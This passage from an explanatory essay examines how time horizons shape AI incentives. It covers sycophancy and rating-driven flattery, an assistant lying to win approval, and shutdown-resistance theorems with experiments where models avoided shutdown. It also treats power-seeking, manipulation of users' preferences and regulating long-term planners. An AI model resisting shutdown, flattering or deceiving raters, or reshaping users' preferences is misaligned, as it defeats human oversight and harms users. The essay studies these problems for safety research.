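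Asking people for their reasons will probably work better than asking for a discount rate, since the rates implied by their answers vary so much with the sum, the delay and the wording. People may also have a motive to mislead. If the town lets impatient residents' weights shrink over time, patient residents will end up with most of the influence, so someone who wants to keep the forest could gain by claiming a discount rate of zero. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) examines how many questions a learner needs when it must also make truthful answers serve the respondent's interest. Even a perfect questionnaire would leave out the people who will live in the town in 2126.

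Honest answers can also conflict. When they join, the naive gym member would ask an AI adviser to make sure they exercise, but at the gym door they would ask it to leave them alone. The adviser could ask in advance which request to follow, much as people lock away savings so they can't spend them later. But the person would answer that question at a particular moment too, and might no longer agree with their answer by the time they reached the door.

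## Training on feedback given before the consequences are known

The gym member's answer depended on when the adviser asked. Developers of chat assistants usually ask for a rating within minutes of a reply, and that rating doesn't change if the advice turns out badly a month later.

### From a click to a training target

Suppose Maya has quarrelled with her sister about who should look after their father, and asks an assistant whether she was in the wrong. The assistant drafts one reply saying that she did nothing wrong and deserves better, and another asking how the quarrel might have looked to her sister. A rater, who may be a user like Maya or someone the developer pays, picks one of them. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a *preference model* learns to predict such choices. It usually turns the choices into scores with the same rule that links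 a person's choices to their rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, with α set to 1. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the first reply, its score should be about 0.85 higher than the second's. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that score well.

If Maya follows the soothing reply and doesn't call her sister, and a month later they are no longer speaking, the training doesn't use that fact. Raising γ wouldn't help, because there is no later reward to weigh. The training misses delayed benefits in the same way. The reply that asked about her sister would still have the lower score if it annoyed Maya that evening but saved the relationship.

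A later outcome can affect the score only if the rater foresees it. A careful rater might guess that the soothing reply will prolong the quarrel and mark it down. But Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant's words influence such guesses. If a shop's AI assistant praises a television, the customer expects to be happy with it and rates the conversation highly. Training then rewards the assistant for raising expectations, even when the television is a bad buy.

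Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human ratings with examples generated from written guidelines. They also say that human feedback still plays a central role, and that most collections of it record short-term preferences.

### The alignment myopia argument

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, give this problem a name. The researchers, from Google, define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They describe four areas of well-being in which the two may come apart:

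| Area | What a user may notice at once | What may follow from long use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | faster work and less effort | weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Social health | company, and advice about other people | poorer social skills, less patience with others, withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | comfort at any hour | emotional dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency | confidence, and a place to explore ideas without judgment | less trust in one's own judgment, reinforced delusions, loss of purpose at work |

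Some of the harm would fall on people who never used the assistant. For example, people add to shared knowledge partly as a by-product of learning things for themselves. If they ask an assistant instead, everyone may have less knowledge to draw on later, even though each user could be right to rate their own answer as helpful.

The argument holds only if people rate a behaviour highly now and that same behaviour harms them later. Denton and colleagues review other people's research and report no experiment of their own. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. They accept that long use can help people, for instance when someone rehearses a difficult conversation, and they don't claim that training methods are the only cause of the harms.

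### People like being told they are right

There is fairly strong evidence that people reward agreement. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

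The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The AI affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. On seven-point scales, people with the affirming AI rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and 0.5 points less willing to make amends than the others did. They also rated its replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

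Ratings and willingness to apologise moved in opposite directions in these experiments, but this isn't evidence of a delayed harm, because Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the chat and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving one making people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their tests, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

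Real conversations show a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or that the user was leaving value judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

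The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings can reflect a harm only once the person has noticed it. Some users had visibly acted against their own values, for example by sending messages that Claude drafted for them, and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Those conversations got a thumbs up less often than average. But where users had visibly adopted a false belief, ratings were above average, presumably because most of them still held it.

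These data can't show that users preferred the disempowering parts. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, they would have missed any regret that came a week later.

User ratings also differ from the score used in training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing by its scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So at least one developer's preference model didn't reproduce the preference for such replies seen in the thumbs-up data, but it didn't correct for it either.

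### What changes after a few weeks

Evidence of later harm is weaker. In their main study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

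*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice helps by having 2,302 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The people who discussed personal problems had slightly lower well-being than the control group right after the chat, but not at the follow-up. Measuring well-being only right after the chat would therefore have made personal advice look worse than it did weeks later.

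The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation. It covered a single chat, with an extra filter that removed harmful replies, and participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. Three weeks is also too short to judge a change of career.

In a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have chatted more. The researchers did randomly assign the topic and whether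 people used text or voice. An expressive voice led to longer chats than text, about 6.2 minutes a day instead of 4.4, but was associated with less emotional dependence for a given amount of use.

Other trials found no harm, or a benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month with an AI designed to seek a relationship with the user had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was precise enough that an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students offered an app built to support well-being became slightly less lonely and gained a slightly stronger sense of belonging than a control group.

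Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI help affects skills such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension in randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People did better while they had the help. After it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A student rating the help while using it would have had good reason to rate it highly, because the harm appeared only afterwards.

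On average, a few weeks of talking to an assistant seems to do little emotional or social harm. Nobody can tell from these trials whether a small drop in satisfaction after three weeks would grow or fade over ten years. Either way, the training method has the same weakness, because ratings given at the end of a reply miss delayed harm, whether large or small.

### Asking after the outcome

Liang and colleagues address this problem by simulating the outcome and collecting the rating afterwards, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They use simulation because waiting a year for each rating would make training too slow and expose real people to bad advice in the meantime.

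Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the models in the shop has it. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An assistant falsely says that one model has 8K. The customer is 90% sure that this is true, so they expect buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest assistant would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. A rater who gives feedback straight away would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer. A rater who first sees a simulation in which the television arrives without 8K would rate the lie at −1, below the honest answer at 0.

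For this to work, the simulator must not rely on what the assistant told the customer, or it would repeat the lie. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant can't improve its score by changing the simulator's assumptions. But the assistant could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

In training, a large language model played the customer, the simulator and the rater. When ratings were given immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 real people, who had to shop for items with particular features. After deciding, buyers learned whether the item met their needs and could keep it or return it.

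| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant.

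Shopping is an easy case because the outcome is a plain fact that someone can learn within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. To rate the replies to Maya this way, a simulator would have to predict how two sisters will get on for years. The formula for the customer's benefit adds up discounted rewards over N steps, with N large enough for the customer to feel the outcome. For a television, those steps end soon after delivery. For a family quarrel, the developer would have to choose N, and therefore an evaluation horizon, and a simulation that stops after a week might still favour the soothing reply. Letting real outcomes shape an overseer's approval can also bring back reward hacking.

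### Early signs of later outcomes

A developer could instead look for something measurable today that predicts how people will be doing later. For example, they could follow several thousand users for a year, find which of the users' answers to questions at the end of a conversation were associated with better lives a year later, and use those answers as the reward.

Whether people feel understood may be a poor early measure of an AI assistant's later benefits, as two of the experiments illustrate. Among people, feeling understood by someone tends to go with later benefits, such as closer relationships. But people who used the sycophantic AI in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood by it, with no detectable gain in how understood they felt by other people or in intellectual humility.

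A measure can also stop working once a developer trains on it. In the shopping study, immediate satisfaction was a useful guide to a decision's true value when people used the assistant trained with hindsight, but it had no significant correlation with that value when they used the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction. The developer would therefore need to repeat the year-long check after each round of training, and may have replaced the assistant before the check is finished. Denton and colleagues add that such studies are hard to run at scale, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to one feature of an assistant.

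Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show people, have faced a similar problem. According to Denton and colleagues, early systems optimised for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms later recognised that these often didn't match what was good for users in the longer run, and began to optimise for "long-term value", which in practice they mostly measured by whether people kept using the platform.

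Optimising for continued use extended the horizon but kept a poor measure of what people want. Someone who opens an app every night and wishes they didn't counts as a success, just like someone who is glad to come back. Optimising for it may even worsen problems such as addiction. Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being or nudging them towards healthier habits, but no one has found a reliable way to optimise for well-being. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who quit because the platform was making them miserable.

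Developers could easily make the same mistake with chat assistants. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming AI made people more inclined to return, and in the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest users were the most emotionally dependent. A developer who rewarded an assistant for the number of users it still had after five years would be using a long horizon but might encourage dependence.

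### Written guidance

Developers can also write a document describing how an assistant should behave, then train the assistant on examples that follow it or have another model grade the assistant's replies against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such documents. They can include behavior that raters don't reward, such as honesty when the truth is unwelcome. Denton and colleagues object that these methods mostly judge single replies, and so don't account for effects that build up over months.

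Suppose such a document tells the assistant to serve users' long-term interests. For Maya, that could mean the next few weeks, when she needs support while caring for her father, or the next thirty years, when she may want a sister. The instruction doesn't specify which period counts, or whether the judge should be Maya tonight, Maya in ten years or the company. In training, the judge may be a model that reads one reply and estimates whether it will be good for her. Flattery about Maya's behaviour is less likely to sway the model's judgement than hers, but both judgements are made before the outcome is known.

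Guidance is easier to apply when it concerns something visible in the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A developer could require advice about a quarrel to include that point of view, and a grader could check for it in seconds. Testing whether the rule leads to fewer broken relationships would require following people over time.

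### Is this paternalism?

If most people choose the agreeable assistant after trying the alternatives, a company may seem arrogant for training it to be less agreeable for their own good. Adults are free to prefer comfort to criticism. Companies have no special knowledge of how to live, and ideas of a good life differ between cultures. Denton and colleagues accept that this difficulty is real. They ask developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. They don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

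Some of the remedies help people get what they already want, without overruling them. The customer wanted an 8K television before the conversation started, and an assistant that admits there are none helps with that aim. The 64% regret rate comes from the customers' own later choices, so no outsider had to decide what was good for them. Much of the case for hindsight feedback rests on examples like this, in which people had a false belief about something they already cared about.

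Maya's case is harder, because she may not regret anything. If she comes to believe that her sister was always selfish, she may be grateful for the soothing reply, much as the users with false beliefs gave Claude a thumbs up. A developer who calls that outcome bad is relying on a view about family or fairness that Maya may not share.

Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it is trying to help. In one of their examples, a resident is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a local forest. An assistant could wrong the resident by pressing them to prioritize either the economy or the forest. On this view, an assistant should give accurate information and help people work out what they value.

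But that approach can be paternalistic too. When Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model, they classed a direct answer to someone who had handed over a value judgment as disempowering, but not a question about the person's own values. Someone who asks "should I take the job?" and gets "what matters most to you?" may feel that the assistant is managing them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone else isn't always a problem, and that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. One compromise is to ask people which kind of help they want, and to answer directly if they prefer that.

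But a company that trains on immediate ratings has also chosen a horizon for its users, and most of them don't know it. If paternalism means deciding for people without asking them, choosing the short horizon can also be called paternalistic.

The charge is also weak where the harm falls on someone else. Maya's sister wasn't part of the conversation, so she couldn't rate it. Residents who ask an assistant about felling the town's forest may like being told that their plan is sensible, but the people who would have walked there in 2090 can't rate the answer.

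## What a longer horizon changes in an AI system's incentives

Future generations can't rate an AI system's behavior today, so a developer might try to serve them by giving the system a longer horizon. But a system that gives distant rewards more weight loses more if someone switches it off, and it can gain more from slow projects, including ones that change what people want.

### What staying switched on is worth

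Suppose the forest manager earns a reward of 1 at every step and nothing after a shutdown. There is a probability p that the town will shut it down before the next step. If the manager stays on, its later rewards are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1−γ). Preventing the shutdown is therefore worth:

$$\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The table gives this value for p = 0.1. The last column covers the case where the town reconsiders at every step, with a 10% chance of shutdown each time, and the manager can permanently disable the switch.

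| γ | Preventing one 10% risk | Removing a 10% risk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 990 |

The manager would give up less than one step's reward to avoid a single 10% risk at γ = 0.9, and almost 100 steps' reward at γ = 0.999.

These figures assume that the manager's reward ends when it is shut down. Its reward could instead depend on the state of the forest, whoever looks after it. If a replacement would earn v per step, preventing the shutdown is worth only pγ(1−v)/(1−γ). That is zero if the replacement is equally good and negative if it is better, in which case the manager gains from a shutdown. A higher γ makes any such gain or loss larger. If v is 0.95, a manager with γ = 0.999 would still give up about five steps of reward to avoid a 10% risk of shutdown.

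### Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a related result for agents that needn't add up discounted rewards. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it regards a shutdown as no worse than a step without discoveries. To be of much use, it should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. With exponential discounting, a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 is enough for this. But then it also prefers discovering nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 facts at step 1 and then being shut down, so it would give up the 50 facts if that prevented the shutdown.

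The general proof needs only a little patience. The agent must sometimes accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and sometimes refuse a gain now that would cost it more later. Thornley then compares carrying on with shutting down partway:

1. Suppose the agent prefers carrying on. Because it is patient, it likes an early loss followed by a larger gain even better. So it also prefers that plan to a shutdown, and would accept the loss to stay on.
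2. Suppose it prefers the shutdown. It likes carrying on better than taking an early gain and a larger later loss. So it also prefers a shutdown to that plan, and would forgo the gain to bring the shutdown about.
3. If it is indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, both conclusions follow.

A more patient agent will accept a larger early loss for the same later gain. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent more useful but also increases the loss it would accept to influence the shutdown button. Training an agent to be impatient would reduce that loss, though even a slightly patient agent would accept some. People would then have to make sure that tampering with the button always meant a larger loss than the agent would accept.

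The proof also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are transitive, and that its preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on which other options are available. It further assumes that the agent cares only about when the shutdown comes and how well it does at each step.

### How many goals favour staying on

Thornley's theorem concerns what a given agent would pay. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how common such incentives are across all the reward functions an agent might have. They define the *power* of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

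$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the highest discounted return available from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state the agent stays in. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Neither figure depends on the discount factor γ. But if the agent can be in either place only every other step, the power is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, which considers only its next move, and close to 7/12 for a very patient one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022)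 suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power, so a low γ may change the kind of power an agent seeks without removing the incentive.

Turner and colleagues then take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. If one state offers all the options of another and more, the first state has more power than the second under at least as many of the resulting reward functions as it has less. This holds for every discount factor γ.

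The effect of patience depends on when options become available. Suppose the forest manager can either shut down or spend a year surveying the land, then choose timber, a nature reserve or a park permanently. The shutdown, the survey year and each permanent use have random rewards. At γ = 0 the manager compares only the shutdown with the survey year, so it prefers the shutdown half the time. Near γ = 1 the survey year hardly matters, and the shutdown is best only if it beats all three permanent uses, which happens a quarter of the time. With nine permanent uses, the shutdown is best a tenth of the time.

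Turner and colleagues' broadest result on shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For most reward functions, such agents avoid a permanent shutdown if they could otherwise stay in one of several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour keeping the character alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their proofs also concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems do not.

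### Which premises are disputed

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions what the theorems imply about real systems, without challenging their proofs. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it in order to save whales. Thorstad would find extra money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An argument from the theorems to catastrophe has to show that agents would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity for it.

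Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With 97 dream states and the three uses of the forest, a very patient manager would choose Dreamland under 97% of reward functions. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, in which case the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

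Reassigning rewards also ignores how an agent came to have its goals. Thorstad argues that someone who helps an old woman across the street didn't come close to having the reversed values and robbing her. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some reward functions more likely than others. But they add that a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify.

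A second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), disputes a premise of another of Thornley's theorems, which states that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. The premise is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the contrasting example of a dog that wants to eat something but drops it when told to. A request to shut down may affect an agent because it is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike disobeying them.

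The paper doesn't discuss the patience theorem, but these two effects interact with patience very differently. Suppose the manager dislikes disobeying as much as losing 50 steps of reward. If the shutdown is otherwise certain, resisting it is worth 9 steps at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, so the dislike outweighs the gain only for the least patient manager. Thornley similarly worries that a trained aversion to tampering might be too weak, or might cover only the kinds of tampering seen in training.

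Evidence of harm can persuade an agent to accept shutdown at any level of patience. Suppose that after the shutdown request, the manager sees a 20% chance that its work does harm worth −10 per step and an 80% chance that the work is still worth 1 per step. It expects −1.2 per step, so it should accept the shutdown, and greater patience strengthens the case. But if it puts the possible harm at −3, it expects +0.2 per step, and at γ = 0.999 it would give up almost 200 steps of reward to stay on. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether an agent would believe the warning and care enough about the harm.

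Even a well-meaning agent may have reason not to defer to a person. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which one the code works on. Because each lacks information the other has, the best strategy can require the AI to sometimes act without deferring, even though the person is rational.

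Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which applies when γ is high enough. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to perfect behaviour in training. So in a new situation, a reward function that favours shutdown is no more likely than a version that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad replies that current AI systems learn general concepts, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. If so, training on some shutdown requests should affect how a system responds to others.

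Experiments don't settle the matter. In one that Thorstad reviews, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models were only solving maths problems, so a model may resist shutdown without caring about the distant future.

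Thorstad warns that overestimating the problem has drawbacks too. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. In one small grid world, an agent has two moves to collect coins but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it about half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves offered a thousand coins. If such an agent managed a forest, it wouldn't fight to stay on, but it also wouldn't ask for another year when the forest needed one.

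### Changing what people want

An agent that will interact with the same people for years may gain by changing their preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the reward function itself change. At each step a person has a state of mind θ (theta), which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how they score the AI's actions. Those actions can in turn alter θ. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise the *real-time reward*, in which the person scores each step as they are at that moment:

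$$R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1})$$

Here x₀ is what happens at the first step, x₁ what happens at the second, and so on, and H is the number of steps that count. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, showing him one conspiracy theory per step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system with a horizon of three or more steps therefore does best by converting Bob.

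Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting with two possible states of mind, no chance events and an influence that can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because the score lost at first is limited, while the gain keeps adding up.

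Suppose Maya rates her assistant's replies at 7 out of 10 on average. The assistant could spend ten conversations, rated 4 each, making her depend on reassurance, after which she would rate every reply at 8. It would lose 30 points over those ten conversations and gain 1 point in each later one. Making her dependent would therefore increase its total rating if its horizon is longer than forty conversations.

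The theorem does not distinguish manipulation from teaching. A beginning violinist who hates the first lessons and loves the later ones may have the same pattern of scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's example with a different story, in which the influence can seem welcome. Whether the influence is good depends on which version of the person should judge it, and the scores don't determine which version that is.

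### A horizon of one step

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives, because a system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. In another of the researchers' examples, clickbait gets a high score immediately but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

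One step is also enough if the person gives the score afterwards. Bob becomes a believer as soon as he sees one conspiracy theory and scores it at +100, so even a system with the shortest horizon gains by showing it to him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with standard training on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative, as with the soothing reply to Maya.

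Letting the original person judge everything also causes problems. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants very much to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his original wishes would keep him working as a poet, even though he would later score every step at −10. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would convert him again whenever he changed his mind.

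The researchers also consider allowing only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having no AI. For Bob, that rules out everything except inaction. They compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### A ban on long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. In response to the risk of losing control, they propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

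*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, describes these agents as advanced systems that can think and act strategically over long periods. Cohen and colleagues want to ban them because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI explains that testers can't easily find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so.

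A law would have to define "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". A chess program can plan to the end of a game without discounting and still be harmless. A legal limit on the discount factor γ would mean little without a rule for how long a time step lasts, because γ applies per step. A limit on task length would be based on what a system can do, regardless of its goals. Many systems also have no explicit γ for an inspector to check.

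*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) points out that Cohen and colleagues don't specify how many resources make a system dangerous. The only specific measure they suggest is the amount of computing used in training, which the EU's AI Act also uses. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But a system can also become better at planning by using more computing while it runs, for example by searching through many possible plans. Its developers can then train it to do in one step what used to take a long search. A threshold based on the original training could miss such a system.

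### Counting actions instead

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating how many actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision. In the simplest version, a regulator allows sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on the length of unsupervised sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message, and leave out internal reasoning. When an agent reached its limit, it would stop or consult a person.

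A limit on actions is attractive because inspectors can count them without knowing what an agent wants or how far ahead it plans. Osogami accepts that the length of a sequence isn't a direct measure of risk, and argues only that longer sequences allow more dangerous combinations. A short sequence can still have lasting effects, since the forest manager could sell every tree with a single message to a contractor. Several agents, each within its own limit, could also do together what none may do alone. Osogami would count their joint actions, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

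A hard limit can also create bad incentives. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts down. If nothing after the last permitted action counts, the agent has no reason to preserve anything for later, just as the forest manager in the final year of a lease has no reason to leave trees standing.

The evidence may also come too late. A regulator can quickly see whether a sequence of nine actions crashed a computer or emptied a bank account. If the nine actions changed how a town manages its forest, the regulator might have to wait thirty years to see the effects before deciding whether to allow sequences of ten actions.

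## Planning over a shorter period than the values cover

The town may care about its forest for a century, but the manager doesn't necessarily have to plan that far ahead. A shorter planning horizon can give better results when forecasts are poor, and it weakens a patient agent's incentives to stay switched on and to change what people want. But if the manager doesn't consider how its actions will affect the forest in year thirty, the people who score those actions have to.

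### Poor forecasts favour shorter plans

Suppose the value of the timber grows by 3% a year, but the manager has only a few years of records and estimates 4%. Its forecast will be about 5% too high after five years and 34% too high after thirty. So the further ahead it plans, the more it relies on the least accurate part of its forecast.

Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates from data how its actions change the state of the world, then follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. The agent may plan with a lower discount factor than the one people will use to judge the results. The paper shows that the harm from errors in the estimates can outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead.

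They attribute this to *overfitting*, which means mistaking chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. At γ = 0 the agent compares only immediate rewards. If it knows those rewards, wrong forecasts can't mislead it, and only one policy can come out best (unless there are ties). At a higher γ, the best policy depends on the forecast. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of policies that could come out best never falls as γ rises. For a problem with ten states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in all but trivial cases. With that many candidates and little data, a bad policy can easily look best by chance.

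They also prove a limit on the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best possible policy is no more than:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here γ_eval is the discount factor used to judge results, and γ is the one used for planning. R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal.

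The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from wrong forecasts, and it grows with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its factor 1/(1−γ)² by 100. The second term shrinks with more data, halving when n quadruples. The sum is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulates. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it shows why a shorter horizon can do better but doesn't guarantee that it will.

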